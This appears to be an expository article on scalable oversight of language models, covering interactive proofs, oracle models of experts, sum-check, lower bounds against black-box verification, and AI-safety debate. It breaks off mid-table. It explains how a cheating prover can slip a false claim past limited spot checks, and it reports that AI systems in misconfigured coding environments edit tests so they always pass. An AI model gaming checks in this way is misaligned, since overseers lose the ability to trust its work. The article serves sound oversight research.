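# Checking language model outputs with few queries to a human expert or a large dataset

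## The problem of checking long outputs with few expensive queries

Language models now write contracts, research reports and legal analyses whose correctness depends on thousands of judgments by a human expert, or on facts scattered through a dataset too large for anyone to read. A full check can take as much work as writing the document by hand. Computer scientists have therefore looked for protocols (fixed rules for questioning a model) that let a checker decide whether an output is correct after consulting the expert or the dataset only a few times. Most of their tools come from complexity theory and cryptography, where researchers have studied since the 1980s how a weak computer can check the work of a powerful, untrusted one.

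*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) considers a model that drafts a law or a legal contract. Every passage has to be right, and whether it is right depends on human judgment, in the worst case a court's. Small mistakes can be expensive. It cites press reports of misplaced commas, one of which cost the US government $38.4 million. A lawyer could read the whole draft, but the model's developer would then be paying for a long and careful reading just to learn whether this one draft is good.

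*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) gives a second example. A model reads hundreds of pages of a company's records and decides which laws the company has broken. The output is only one yes or no per law, but the straightforward way to verify it is to have an expert read all the pages. The work needed to check an output depends on the amount of judgment behind it, which can be large even when the output is short. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) adds a case without an expert, in which a model trained on a large public dataset such as the web gives an answer and the checker wants to confirm it with very few look-ups.

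The difficulty of checking also depends on the claim. A model can often cite a page proving that the company broke a particular waste-disposal law, so the expert only has to read that page. But no single page can prove that the company broke no law at all, so an expert who wants to be certain has to read everything. Similarly, one look-up can confirm that a sentence appears on a given web page, but confirming that it appears nowhere on the web requires looking up every page.

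The wider problem is called scalable oversight. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) uses the term for situations in which a designer knows the right objective, or can at least consult a person about it, but can't evaluate it often. Its example is an office-cleaning robot, which would ideally be scored on how happy the user is after inspecting the result for a few hours. Users can't spend that long on every training example, so the robot learns from signals that are easier to obtain, such as whether any dirt is visible, and a mess hidden under the rug does not affect those signals. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) shifts the emphasis from limited human time to limited human ability, and defines the problem as supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires.

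The two definitions differ when no amount of expert time would settle the question. Protocols with few queries mostly address the 2016 version. They assume that enough human judgments would give the right verdict, and they reduce how many are needed. Chen and colleagues list as an open problem the harder case, in which the checker has no description at all of the procedure for the task. AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory*, a page in the research agenda of the UK government's AI Security Institute, gives a definition between the two: correctly rewarding the behaviour that developers intend even when people cannot judge it efficiently. The subject is still at the research stage, and *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a frontier AI developer using a scalable oversight protocol in production.

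### The expert or the dataset as an oracle

To prove that a certain number of questions is enough, we need a mathematical model of the expert. We can use an oracle from complexity theory, which is a function O: {0,1}^l → {0,1} that we can query without seeing how it works. The oracle takes a question written as a string of l bits, such as "Does clause 212 still protect the buyer if the seller goes bankrupt?", and returns a single bit for yes or no. Each question counts as one step, however long the expert thinks about it.

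The same device covers more than lawyers. Brown-Cohen and colleagues include search results, readings from a camera or sensor, and the responses of other software. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) uses a physician who judges whether an employee is fit to work at heights, and a laboratory test that measures whether a candidate drug binds to its target. In each case the checker can get an answer but has no usable description of the process that produces it. The classical methods for checking computations need such a description, so they do not carry over directly.

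The task is then an ordinary computation that sometimes calls the oracle. Chen and colleagues write it as an oracle circuit, which is a diagram of AND, OR and NOT gates together with ℓ oracle gates that each send one question to the oracle. For a contract with 1,000 clauses, the simplest such circuit has 1,000 oracle gates, one per clause, feeding an AND gate that outputs 1 only if every answer is yes. The model's claim is that C^O(x) = 1, where C is the circuit, O is the lawyer and x is the model's contract. Running the circuit directly takes ℓ = 1,000 questions. Real clauses interact, and if the lawyer also has to rule on whether each pair conflicts, that adds 499,500 questions.

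A checker could write out all the questions about the contract before asking any of them, but in other tasks some questions depend on earlier answers. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe a researcher who asks a model for a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of existing studies, on whether caffeine helps college students learn. One instruction is to leave out studies with clear methodological flaws, and deciding whether a flaw is clear takes human judgment. Any later question about the remaining studies depends on those judgments. Such queries are adaptive, and d is the number of successive levels of them.

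The model idealises the expert. Guan and colleagues define an oracle as a fixed function, so its answer to a question does not depend on earlier questions. People, however, get tired, change their minds and disagree with one another. Brown-Cohen and colleagues partly address this by letting the oracle be random, so that a question might have a three-in-four chance of a yes. They leave open what happens if the oracle is wrong on some set of questions. In the basic model, "correct" means "implied by the oracle's answers", so even a protocol that works perfectly will reproduce the expert's errors.

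### Provers, verifiers and what a check costs

An interactive proof is a conversation between a powerful, untrusted prover and a weak, trusted verifier. Here the prover is the AI model. At the end, the verifier accepts or rejects the prover's claim. In work on debate, where two provers argue opposite claims, the verifier is also called the judge.

The verifier is sometimes, but not always, the human expert. In *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), the person using the model is the verifier and may carry out a check incorrectly, so the guarantee includes a term for human error. In the work of Brown-Cohen and colleagues and of Chen and colleagues, the human can instead serve as the oracle. The verifier is then whoever or whatever follows the protocol, possibly a short program, and queries the expert when the protocol requires it.

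A protocol needs completeness and a low soundness error. Completeness means that the verifier accepts a correct claim from an honest prover, either always or with high probability. The soundness error is the highest probability with which the verifier accepts a false claim, whatever a cheating prover does. Both are necessary because a verifier could achieve zero soundness error by rejecting everything, or perfect completeness by accepting everything. The probability in the soundness error comes from the verifier's random choices, and the bound requires no assumption about the model's motives, so it covers both a model that has made an honest mistake and one that is working hard to conceal a false claim.

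The main theorem of Guan and colleagues gives an error of 1/3, which repetition reduces quickly. If a verifier runs such a protocol ten times with fresh random choices and accepts only if all ten runs succeed, it accepts a false claim with probability at most (1/3)^10, or 1 in 59,049, but it makes ten times as many queries. Some protocols have statistical soundness, which holds even against a prover with unlimited computing power. Others have only computational soundness, which holds against provers with realistic computing power and rests on a cryptographic assumption, for instance that nobody can feasibly find two different files with the same digital fingerprint.

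Researchers compare protocols by the verifier's running time, the number of oracle queries it makes, the number of bits and rounds of communication, and the honest prover's running time. The baseline is the verifier doing the computation alone, which for the contract takes 1,000 queries and no communication. Prover time matters because the early theory let the prover compute without limit, which no AI model can do. In a doubly-efficient protocol, the honest prover needs only polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input length, and the verifier needs far less time than the computation itself would take.

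### Why a random sample is not enough

The obvious way to reduce the lawyer's work is to check a few clauses at random. Suppose exactly one clause in the 1,000-clause contract is bad. A lawyer who reads 30 clauses picked at random has a 3% chance of finding it, so this check has a soundness error of 97%. For a 95% chance, the lawyer would have to read 950 clauses, which is nearly the whole contract.

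Now suppose that 100 of the 1,000 clauses are bad. Each reading has a 90% chance of picking a good clause, so the chance that 29 readings all pick good ones is about 0.9^29, or 5%. Twenty-nine readings therefore find at least one bad clause about 95% of the time. If only 1% of the clauses are bad, the same confidence takes about 260 readings.

If a fraction ε of the answers is wrong, the probability that q random checks miss every wrong answer is at most (1 − ε)^q. Chen and colleagues set q = 2/ε in one of their protocols, which brings this probability below 1/e², about 14%. The bound does not depend on the length of the contract, so if a tenth of the clauses are bad, 29 readings do about as well on a million clauses as on a thousand.

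A cheating prover need not meet that condition. The soundness error is measured in the worst case, which for a contract is one bad clause in the right place. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2024) illustrates the danger with Robert Moses, the New York official described in Robert Caro's *The Power Broker*. Moses drafted state laws in which a few key phrases gave him enormous power, and the legislators who sponsored and passed them did not know how much. A check of thirty random sentences from one of his bills would very probably have missed those phrases.

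Whether a single wrong answer can do this much damage depends on how the task combines the answers. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) considers a claim that counts as true if a majority of the published papers in a field are sound and support it. Suppose the model lists two thirds of the papers as sound and supportive. If the claim is false, at most half of the papers really are, so the model has misreported at least a sixth of all the papers (2/3 − 1/2), which is at least a quarter of those it listed. One random pick from the list then finds a misreported paper with probability at least 1/4, and eleven independent picks find one about 96% of the time. But if the model lists 50 papers out of 99, one misreported paper is enough to overturn the majority, so the checker must go through all 50.

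Better sampling will not remove this obstacle in general. Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2024), in *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist*, proved that no succinct proof system works for every computation that queries a random oracle, a function whose answers are independent random bits. A proof system is succinct if the verifier does far less work than the computation. Intuitively, as Chen and colleagues explain, the verifier has to check every answer if the output depends on every answer being right.

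A protocol with few queries therefore has to assume something extra. Debate adds a second model that has an incentive to point out the bad clause. Chen and colleagues require either that the computation be robust, meaning its output stays the same when a small fraction of answers are wrong, or that the oracle have a particular algebraic structure. Chiesa and colleagues assume that the expert or laboratory digitally signs each answer, so a verifier can recognise a genuine answer without asking again.

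Spot checks can fail even when errors are plentiful. In the caffeine example, suppose the model has a verdict on each of 10,000 studies and the verifier asks to see 30 of them. Unless the model has fixed its full list of verdicts beforehand, it can give honest verdicts on those 30 and use different ones to compute its statistics. The verifier also has to know that the final figure follows from the verdicts, without reading all 10,000. And when queries are adaptive, a correct answer doesn't help if an earlier verdict should have led the model to ask a different question. Much of the design of the single-model protocols addresses these three problems.

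### Whose queries count

In theorems where one query or thirty are enough, that number covers only the verifier's queries. The prover usually makes many more. In the protocols of Chen and colleagues for robust computations, the honest prover first runs the whole computation and records all ℓ questions with their answers. The verifier then asks the oracle a few of those questions.

When the oracle is a dataset, the prover can in principle look everything up, which takes only computing time. But if the model had to consult a lawyer 1,000 times to prove that its contract is sound, the protocol would save nothing. Brown-Cohen and colleagues address this by treating a prover's query as the model's prediction of what a human would say, based on its training data and what it learned during later training. A verifier's query is an actual question to a human rater. The protocol therefore needs exactly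 as many human judgments as there are verifier queries, however many predictions the model makes.

The predictions are not enough by themselves. Brown-Cohen and Irving consider a model that carries out the entire meta-analysis and fills in each expert judgment with its own guess. Nobody would have grounds to trust the result without checking the guesses, and checking all of them would require the expert to make every judgment anyway. The verifier instead uses a few real queries to check the predictions against the expert's judgment.

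In this arrangement, an honest model must correctly predict nearly all the oracle's answers. With a single prover, poor predictions mainly damage completeness. The verifier may reject true claims, but false claims are no more likely to pass because it still consults the real expert. Suppose a model predicts the lawyer's answers correctly 99% of the time, and the verifier makes 30 random checks and rejects at the first mismatch. An honest model passes with probability 0.99^30, about 74%, so the verifier rejects about a quarter of its correct work. Brown-Cohen and colleagues concede that their assumption of very accurate predictions may overestimate AI systems, and they ask whether provers with an approximately correct oracle would be enough. The assumption looks even harder to meet for laboratory tests, because a result that a model could predict reliably would hardly need a test, so the honest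 prover would often have to run the experiments.

### Why training makes the problem acute

A person who receives one contract from a model can pay a lawyer to read it once, but training requires many such checks. In reinforcement learning, a model produces an output, receives a score called the reward, and becomes more likely to produce outputs like those that scored well. Each output needs its own score, so the cost of one check is multiplied by the number of labels in the run. Go-playing programs could learn from enormous numbers of games because a simple program can tell who won. Li and colleagues credit automatic rewards, such as numerical solutions and test cases for code, with much of the recent progress in AI, and observe that they become harder to devise as tasks grow broader and less well defined. A faulty reward can be worse than an expensive one. Li and colleagues note that in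 slightly misconfigured programming environments, AI systems often edit the tests so that they always pass, and some have gone on to act dishonestly in settings unrelated to code. Brown-Cohen and Irving therefore argue that supervision should create the same incentives that unlimited human judgment would. Chen and colleagues use the term "verifiable training protocols" for attempts to do this with interactive proofs. These are training procedures whose reward comes from a check with a stated bound on the probability of accepting a wrong output. If that bound is small, a model that submits a false claim seldom earns the reward for a true one, even though the expert has looked at only a small part of its work.

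## Classical interactive proofs and why they fail for black-box oracles, 1985–2025

Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced interactive proofs in 1985, and László Babai proposed a similar model that year. Until then, complexity theorists had mostly treated a proof as a fixed text. The class NP contains claims with a written proof short enough for a computer to check in polynomial time. For example, a single page of a company's records might prove that it broke a waste-disposal law. The class co-NP contains the opposite claims, such as that no page shows a violation. Most complexity theorists believe that many of these have no short written proof.

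An interactive proof can sometimes establish a claim that has no known short written proof. *The Random Oracle Hypothesis is False* (Chang, Chor and colleagues, 1997) describes a protocol for two networks of n points joined by lines. The prover claims that the networks differ, meaning that no renaming of the points turns one into the other. The verifier secretly picks one network at random, shuffles the names of its points, and asks the prover which network it picked. If the networks differ, a prover with enough computing power can always tell. If they are the same up to renaming, the shuffled copy gives no information about which one the verifier picked, so the prover can only guess. The probability that a cheating prover guesses right in all of n repetitions is 2^−n, which is about one in a million for networks of 20 points.

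### Checking a huge sum at random points

The best-known tool of the field is the sum-check protocol, which grew out of 1989 work by Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan. It lets a weak verifier check the sum of an enormous number of terms. Suppose the prover claims that exactly 3 of the 8 settings of the variables make the formula (x₁ OR x₂) AND x₃ true, where each variable is 0 or 1. The verifier can check this by trying all 8, but a formula with 100 variables has 2^100 settings, or about 10^30, which is too many to try.

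The verifier first turns the formula into a polynomial. AND becomes multiplication and x₁ OR x₂ becomes x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂, which gives

g(x₁, x₂, x₃) = (x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂)·x₃.

This polynomial equals 1 when the formula is true and 0 when it is false, so the prover's claim is that the eight values of g add up to 3. Unlike the formula, g also has a value at points such as (37, 5, 20). Both parties calculate modulo 101, which means that they keep only the remainder after dividing by 101. The protocol then removes one variable per round:

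1. The prover adds up g over all settings of x₂ and x₃, leaves x₁ open, and sends the result, g₁(X) = X + 1. The verifier checks that g₁(0) + g₁(1) = 1 + 2 = 3, as the prover claimed. It then picks a random number, say 37, and computes g₁(37) = 38. The prover now has to show that the remaining terms add up to 38 when x₁ = 37.
2. The prover sends g₂(X) = 37 − 36X. The verifier checks that g₂(0) + g₂(1) = 37 + 1 = 38, picks 5, and computes g₂(5) = −143, which is 59 modulo 101.
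3. The prover sends g₃(X) = 59X. The verifier checks that g₃(0) + g₃(1) = 59, picks 20, and computes g₃(20) = 1,180, which is 69 modulo 101.

At the end, the verifier puts the numbers 37, 5 and 20 into g itself. It gets 69 as well, so it accepts.

Now suppose the prover claims that the sum is 4. It can't send the true g₁, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 3, so it has to send a different line, such as 2X + 1, whose values there add up to 4. At the random point 37 this line has the value 75, while the true value is 38, so the prover's new claim is also false. Two different lines cross at most once, so a false claim leads to a true one in a given round only if the verifier picks the crossing point, which has a probability of 1/101. Over three rounds the soundness error is at most 3/101, or about 3%.

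Two different polynomials of degree k in one variable agree at most at k points. With n variables and arithmetic modulo a prime p, the soundness error is at most nk/p. For 100 variables, degree 3 and the prime 2^127 − 1, this bound is less than 10^−35. The verifier runs 100 short rounds and evaluates the polynomial once, instead of adding up 10^30 terms.

### What the classical protocols achieve

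With this technique, Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan showed that every co-NP claim has an interactive proof. Shamir soon extended the result to IP = PSPACE, which means that the problems that have an interactive proof with a polynomial-time verifier (IP) are exactly those that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes (PSPACE). But the honest prover in these protocols may need exponential time. In the sum-check for 100 variables, it has to add up about 10^30 terms to write its first message.

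Probabilistically checkable proofs (PCPs) reduce how much the verifier reads. The prover writes the proof in a special redundant format, and the verifier looks at a few randomly chosen bits. Fortnow states the main theorem in *The Role of Relativization in Complexity Theory* (1994); Sanjeev Arora and four co-authors had proved it two years earlier. Every true NP claim has a proof that the verifier can check by reading only a constant number of bits, no matter how long the proof is. The verifier always accepts a correct proof, and it accepts any supposed proof of a false claim with probability at most 1/2.

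A PCP must stay fixed while the verifier reads it. If the verifier asked a model for the bits it wanted, the model could invent each answer to suit the question. Joe Kilian solved this in 1992 by making the prover commit to the proof in advance. The prover compresses the whole proof into a short fingerprint with a cryptographic hash function, and only then learns which bits the verifier will read. It can't change those bits unless it finds two texts with the same fingerprint. In the resulting succinct argument, the parties exchange far fewer bits than the proof contains, but soundness holds only against provers with limited computing power. Silvio Micali's *Computationally Sound Proofs* (2000) removed the interaction by using the hash function to choose which bits to read. According to Chen and colleagues, descendants of these protocols are already in wide use.

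In 2008, Goldwasser, Yael Kalai and Guy Rothblum reduced the work of both the prover and the verifier without using cryptography. Their protocol applies sum-check to a circuit one layer at a time, starting from the output. The honest prover takes time polynomial in the size of the circuit. The verifier's time grows with the length of the input and the number of layers, up to logarithmic factors. For a circuit with a million gates in 20 layers, the verifier goes through 20 layers of sum-check instead of evaluating every gate. This was the first general doubly-efficient proof, and it has statistical soundness. The circuit must have a short, regular description, because otherwise the verifier would have to read all of it.

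### Where the verifier needs the written computation

In the sum-check example, the verifier got everything from the prover except the last number, g(37, 5, 20), which it computed from the formula. The whole guarantee depends on that computation. Suppose instead that a contract has eight clauses, numbered 000 to 111 in binary, and the prover claims a lawyer would approve exactly three of them. The prover can find a polynomial that matches the lawyer's eight answers and go through the same three rounds. At the end, the verifier needs the polynomial's value at (37, 5, 20), but the lawyer can only rule on the eight clauses, and (37, 5, 20) isn't one of them.

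The simplest matching polynomial has degree at most 1 in each variable. Its value at (37, 5, 20) is a weighted sum of all eight of the lawyer's real answers, and every weight is nonzero. To calculate this value, the verifier would therefore have to ask about every clause, which the protocol is meant to avoid. If the verifier took the value from the prover instead, it would have nothing to check the prover against.

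PCPs and succinct arguments have the same limitation. They encode the steps of a computation, so the prover needs a description of each gate. Chiesa and Liu (2020), in *On the Impossibility of Probabilistic Proofs in Relativized Worlds*, point to a practical consequence in cryptography. If a computation applies a hash function many times, the work of proving it usually grows with the size of the circuit for that function. Cryptographers have therefore designed special hash functions with small circuits, but they can't do the same for a lawyer's judgment, because it has no known circuit.

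Complexity theorists say a protocol relativizes if it remains complete and sound whenever the computation, the prover and the verifier are all given the same oracle, for every possible oracle. An ordinary written proof relativizes, because the prover can list every query and answer and the verifier can repeat the queries, but this saves the verifier no queries. The proof of IP = PSPACE does not relativize, because it needs the oracle's values at points where the oracle is undefined.

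Relativization was originally a way to study the limits of proof techniques. In 1975 Theodore Baker, John Gill and Robert Solovay found one oracle that makes P equal to NP and another that makes them differ, where P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. An argument that works for every oracle therefore can't settle whether P equals NP. Fortnow observed in 1994 that complexity theory had produced hundreds of results since 1975, and that the only real exceptions to relativization came from interactive proofs. He attributed those exceptions to algebra, specifically the step of turning formulas into polynomials.

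### One changed answer and the parity lower bound

The failure of sum-check leaves open whether another protocol could work, but a short argument rules this out for at least one task. Suppose a computation makes ℓ yes-or-no queries to the oracle and outputs the parity of the answers, which is whether the number of yes answers is odd or even. Changing any single answer changes the output. Now take any protocol for this task in which the verifier makes at most m oracle queries and accepts a true claim from the honest prover with probability at least c, with no limit on message length or the verifier's computation time.

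Let O be an oracle with an odd number of yes answers, so that the claim "the parity is odd" is true. Let i be one of the ℓ questions, picked at random, and let O′ be the oracle that differs from O only in its answer to question i. Under O′ the parity is even, so the claim is false. A cheating prover can run the honest prover's program and supply the answer from O whenever the program asks question i. The verifier then receives exactly the messages that an honest prover would have sent under O.

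When the verifier consults O′, it receives the same messages and oracle answers as in the honest conversation until it asks question i. In the honest conversation it asks at most m questions, and the random choice of i does not affect which ones, so the probability that question i is among them is at most m/ℓ. Averaged over i, the verifier therefore accepts the false claim with probability at least c − m/ℓ, so this bound holds for at least one i.

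If the soundness error is to be at most s, the verifier therefore needs

m ≥ (c − s)·ℓ

queries. With 1,000 questions, an honest prover that always succeeds and a soundness error of 1/3, that means at least 667 queries. A verifier that makes only 30 will accept some false claim at least 97% of the time.

Random checking reaches this limit. The prover sends all ℓ answers, and the verifier computes their parity and checks m different answers, chosen at random, with the oracle. A false claim requires at least one wrong answer, and the verifier misses it with probability at most 1 − m/ℓ, which matches the lower bound for c = 1. For parity, then, no interaction with a single prover, however long, improves on checking a random sample.

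The argument also applies to the claim that every clause of a contract is good. The verifier again needs 667 queries to distinguish a lawyer who approves all 1,000 clauses from one who rejects a single clause. But one bad clause is enough to prove a contract bad, while no small set of answers can prove that the parity is odd or even. Parity is also hard for every pattern of answers, which makes it suitable for theorems about typical oracles.

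### Which kinds of proof the general theorems exclude

In the earliest of these theorems, Sipser and Fortnow (1988, *Are there interactive protocols for co-NP languages?*) constructed an oracle for which some co-NP problem has no interactive proof with one prover. As Fortnow recounts, they conjectured that the same was true without any oracle. Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan refuted the conjecture a year later by showing that every co-NP problem has an interactive proof. The theorem about the oracle remained correct, but it was a mistake to treat it as evidence about computations with a written description.

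Chang and colleagues proved that IP and PSPACE differ with probability 1 for a random oracle, so the 1988 oracle was not unusual. Their proof uses the parity of the oracle's answers to all 2^n questions of length n. Changing one answer flips the parity, but for n = 100, a verifier that makes n³, or a million, queries finds the changed answer with probability below 10^−24. Any fixed verifier errs on more than a third of the oracles at every sufficiently large length. Over a series of widely spaced lengths, the chance that it is right at the first j of them is at most (2/3)^j, which shrinks to zero as j grows. Verifiers are programs, which can be put in a numbered list, so with probability 1 none of them works.

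The same paper extends the result to co-NP, which requires a claim other than parity. An example is the claim that, in a contract with 1,024 sections of ten clauses each, no section consists entirely of bad clauses. One such section would refute the claim, but confirming it is hard. If a fair coin flip decides the verdict on each clause, the claim is true about 37% of the time, so true and false cases are both common. A cheating prover can start from a contract for which the claim is true. Changing the verdicts in one random section so that all ten clauses are bad makes the claim false, and a verifier with few queries will seldom check that section. Chang and colleagues also extended their results to several cooperating provers that cannot communicate with one another.

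Their result depends on a clear gap between the probabilities of accepting true and false claims. They define a weaker model in which the verifier only has to accept true claims with probability above one half and false claims with probability below one half. In this model, the equality with PSPACE holds for every oracle, but the two probabilities can be so close that a verifier would need exponentially many repetitions to tell true claims from false ones. The parity bound also depends on the size of the gap, since a single query is enough if the gap only has to be 1/ℓ.

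Chiesa and Liu studied how much work a proof can save, rather than which problems have proofs. They showed that, relative to a random oracle, some computations of t steps require every PCP verifier to spend time proportional to t. For some claims that a suitable document of length t exists, the verifier must read a number of proof bits proportional to t. In these cases, a PCP saves at most a constant factor over running the computation or reading the document. They note that these results carry over to interactive proofs and to interactive oracle proofs, in which the prover sends several long messages and the verifier reads a few bits of each.

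All of these theorems assume statistical soundness, so they left open computationally sound protocols like Kilian's. Barbara and colleagues settled that case for random oracles in a paper in the proceedings of the Theory of Cryptography Conference in December 2025. Their cheating prover uses the parity trick efficiently. It computes the true parity, claims the opposite, picks a question i itself, and runs the honest prover with that one answer reversed. A random table with one random answer reversed is still a random table, so the honest prover's program behaves as usual. The cheating prover needs only t more queries than the honest prover, so assuming that some computations are infeasible does not protect the verifier.

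They proved two limits. The verifier's oracle queries must grow in proportion to the length t of the computation, even if the prover can send very long messages. For claims that some document of length t exists, the prover's messages must also grow in proportion to t, even if the verifier can make polynomially many queries. The limit on messages follows from a counting argument. If the prover sends far fewer than t bits, there are far fewer than 2^t possible messages, so the verifier's queries across all of them would cover only a tiny fraction of the 2^t possible documents. Both limits hold whether the prover sends a single message or has a conversation with the verifier.

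### Does a proof have to relativize to matter for AI safety?

Chen and colleagues report that in 2025 the alignment team at AISI drew a heuristic from this work, that an interactive proof result has to relativize to be relevant to AI safety. One reason is that nobody can extend a human judge's judgment to points like (37, 5, 20). Guan and colleagues add that nobody knows what capabilities future AI systems will have, which is a reason to prefer guarantees that hold for any oracle. On this view, IP = PSPACE doesn't help anyone check a legal contract. What the heuristic means depends on who does the checking, since there is no black box when a computer can verify an output completely, as with a formal mathematical proof.

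One objection is that the impossibility theorems use oracles unlike any real expert. Fortnow argued in 1994 that researchers should infer nothing about ordinary computation from random oracles. A random oracle contains a great deal of information, and one can design a problem specifically to exploit it. A lawyer's answers follow from statutes and precedents, and a model can learn to predict many of them, which would be impossible if they were random. Chiesa and Liu explain informally why this could matter. If a verifier could learn the oracle from a few queries, it could simulate each oracle call itself and then use the ordinary methods.

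Predictability alone does not defeat the parity argument, which requires only that O and O′ both be possible as far as the verifier knows, not that O be random. Suppose that 950 of the 1,000 clauses are standard and the verifier can work out the lawyer's verdict on each with certainty, while each of the other 50 could go either way. The cheater then changes one of the 50, and the verifier needs at least 34 queries instead of 667. This saving requires that the verifier, not just the prover, know the 950 verdicts with certainty. If the verifier is only 99% sure of each of the 1,000 verdicts, any one of them could still be the changed one, and the worst-case bound remains 667.

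Structure helps when it prevents one answer from changing alone, as it does in low-degree polynomials. Two different polynomials of total degree 3 modulo 101 disagree on at least 98/101 of all points, so a cheater can't turn one into another by changing a single value. Barbara and colleagues say their technique therefore does not seem useful for such oracles. Fortnow proved that IP = PSPACE holds for oracles that already contain the values of their own polynomial extension. In *On Succinct Non-Interactive Arguments in Relativized Worlds* (2022), Chen, Chiesa and Spooner used a cryptographic hash function to construct succinct arguments for computations that query a random low-degree polynomial.

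Chiesa and Liu proved that if soundness must be statistical, there is no general way to reduce how much of a proof the verifier reads, even when the oracle is a random low-degree one. They proved the same for oracles that represent a mathematical group, which are widely used in cryptography. The succinct arguments of 2022 avoid this limit only because they require just computational soundness.

The objection therefore seems weak at present for human judgment, and AISI's rule is a good default for the lawyer. A court can strike down clause 212 without changing its view of any other clause, and the cheating prover needs exactly that freedom. Nobody has shown that an expert's answers constrain one another in anything like the way a polynomial's values do. The objection is much stronger for a dataset such as the web, and AISI's rule is too strict there, because someone who holds the whole table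 can add the structure by computing a polynomial encoding of it.

The rule also doesn't forbid every single-model protocol that treats the expert as a black box. The theorems rule out protocols that work for all computations, and their proofs rely on tasks in which a few changed answers reverse the output. In 2026, Chen and colleagues excluded such tasks while keeping the oracle arbitrary. The earlier response was debate, in which adding a second prover recovers the power of PSPACE for every oracle. If two provers disagree about the parity of 1,000 answers, they can keep halving the list until they disagree about a single answer, and one query to the expert then shows which of them is wrong.

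## Debate between two models and the obfuscated arguments problem, 2018–2020

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed to train AI models by having two of them argue before a human judge. The three researchers, then at OpenAI, wanted a training signal for answers that people can't check directly. Each debate is a game:

1. Both models receive a question.
2. Each model states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
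3. The models take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the exchange and decides which model told the most useful truth.
5. One model's gain is the other's loss, so neither profits from helping its opponent.

During training, two copies of the same network debate each other, much as Go programs train by playing against themselves. Afterwards, a user can ask for an answer without holding a debate. Human time is expensive even for short debates, so Irving and colleagues suggest training another model to predict the judge's verdicts and asking people to judge only some of the debates.

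In one of their examples, Alice and Bob debate where a traveller should go on vacation. Alice suggests Alaska, and Bob suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate continues until one side sees no way to change the judge's mind and gives up. Each reply reveals something the judge had not considered, so a judge who stopped listening early could pick the wrong destination.

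The judge never hears most of what matters to the choice, such as the quality of the beaches or Alaska's summer weather. If Alice switched to Hawaii on her second turn, she would concede that Bali is better than Alaska and so lose. A debater also needs to refute only one of the opponent's points to win, whereas speakers in ordinary debating competitions lose marks for every point they leave unanswered.

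### How one path can stand for the whole tree

The possible statements and replies form a tree. With ten possible statements at each of 20 turns, there are 10^20 different debates, and the judge reads one of them. That debate is informative because each side chose its moves to win. If Bob had a reply to Alaska that was better than Bali, he would have used it. Similarly, an amateur who can't evaluate a professional's Go moves can still count the score at the end of a game and learn who probably played better.

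Irving and colleagues use counting primes to illustrate how debate reduces the judge's work. Suppose Alice claims that there are 7 primes from 1 to 16, when there are 6. The judge asks her to split the total between the two halves of the range. The true counts are 4 and 2, so she has to lie about at least one half to reach 7. She claims 4 primes from 1 to 8 and 3 from 9 to 16, and Bob, her opponent, points to the upper half. She then claims 1 prime from 9 to 12 and 2 from 13 to 16, and Bob again points to the upper half. After two more splits, Alice has to claim that 15 is prime, and the judge only needs to notice that 15 = 3 × 5. For the numbers up to 2^100, the same procedure takes 100 splits, so the judge checks 100 additions and tests one number, although no one could list all the numbers in the range.

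To find out how far this goes, Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a polynomial-time algorithm H and let the debaters compute without limit. If H answers a question q alone, it can solve the problems in P. If one model supplies evidence x for H to check, H can solve the problems in NP. An opponent who may reply with any y adds another condition: there must be an x such that, for every y, H still accepts. A longer debate continues the pattern:

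∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1.

Here ∃ means "there is" and ∀ means "for every". If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, perfectly played debates solve exactly the problems in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with polynomial memory (the theorem DEBATE = PSPACE).

Debate can't solve problems outside PSPACE, because a computer can go through all possible debates one at a time, keeping only the current one in memory. Debate can also solve every problem in PSPACE. Suppose a computation uses little memory but runs for 2^100 steps. Alice claims a final result and states what the memory contained at the halfway point. Bob challenges the first half if her halfway state is wrong, or the second half if that state is right but her final result is false. They repeat this on the challenged half, and after 100 halvings they disagree about a single step,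 which the judge carries out.

If that step is an oracle query, the judge makes that query. The argument uses the oracle nowhere else, so it works for every oracle. Unlike sum-check, a debate never needs a value that the oracle can't supply, because its last query is always one that the original computation would make.

The mathematical idea behind debate is older than the proposal to use it for training. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, trace the idea to work by Chandra and co-authors in 1981 on arguments between provers with unlimited computing power, and to stronger results by Feige and Kilian in 1997.

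### The 2018 experiment with handwritten digits

Language models in 2018 were too weak for a real debate, so Irving and colleagues tested debate on MNIST, a standard dataset of small images of handwritten digits. They first trained a neural network, the judge, to recognise a digit from a few random nonzero pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time with six pixels and 48.2% with four.

Two programs that saw the whole image debated which digit it showed, before a judge that saw only the pixels they revealed. One argued for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one. They took turns revealing one nonzero pixel each, and they could not misreport its position or value. After the last pixel, the judge chose whichever of the two digits it scored higher. The debaters were search programs, not trained models, and before each move they simulated 10,000 continuations with full access to the judge.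 The liar could try all nine wrong digits in separate games, and the honest program got credit for an image only if every lie failed.

The table gives the judge's accuracy in the 2018 experiment, averaged over which side moved first.

| Pixels shown | Random pixels | Debate, liar need not fix a digit | Debate, liar fixes a digit first |
|---|---|---|---|
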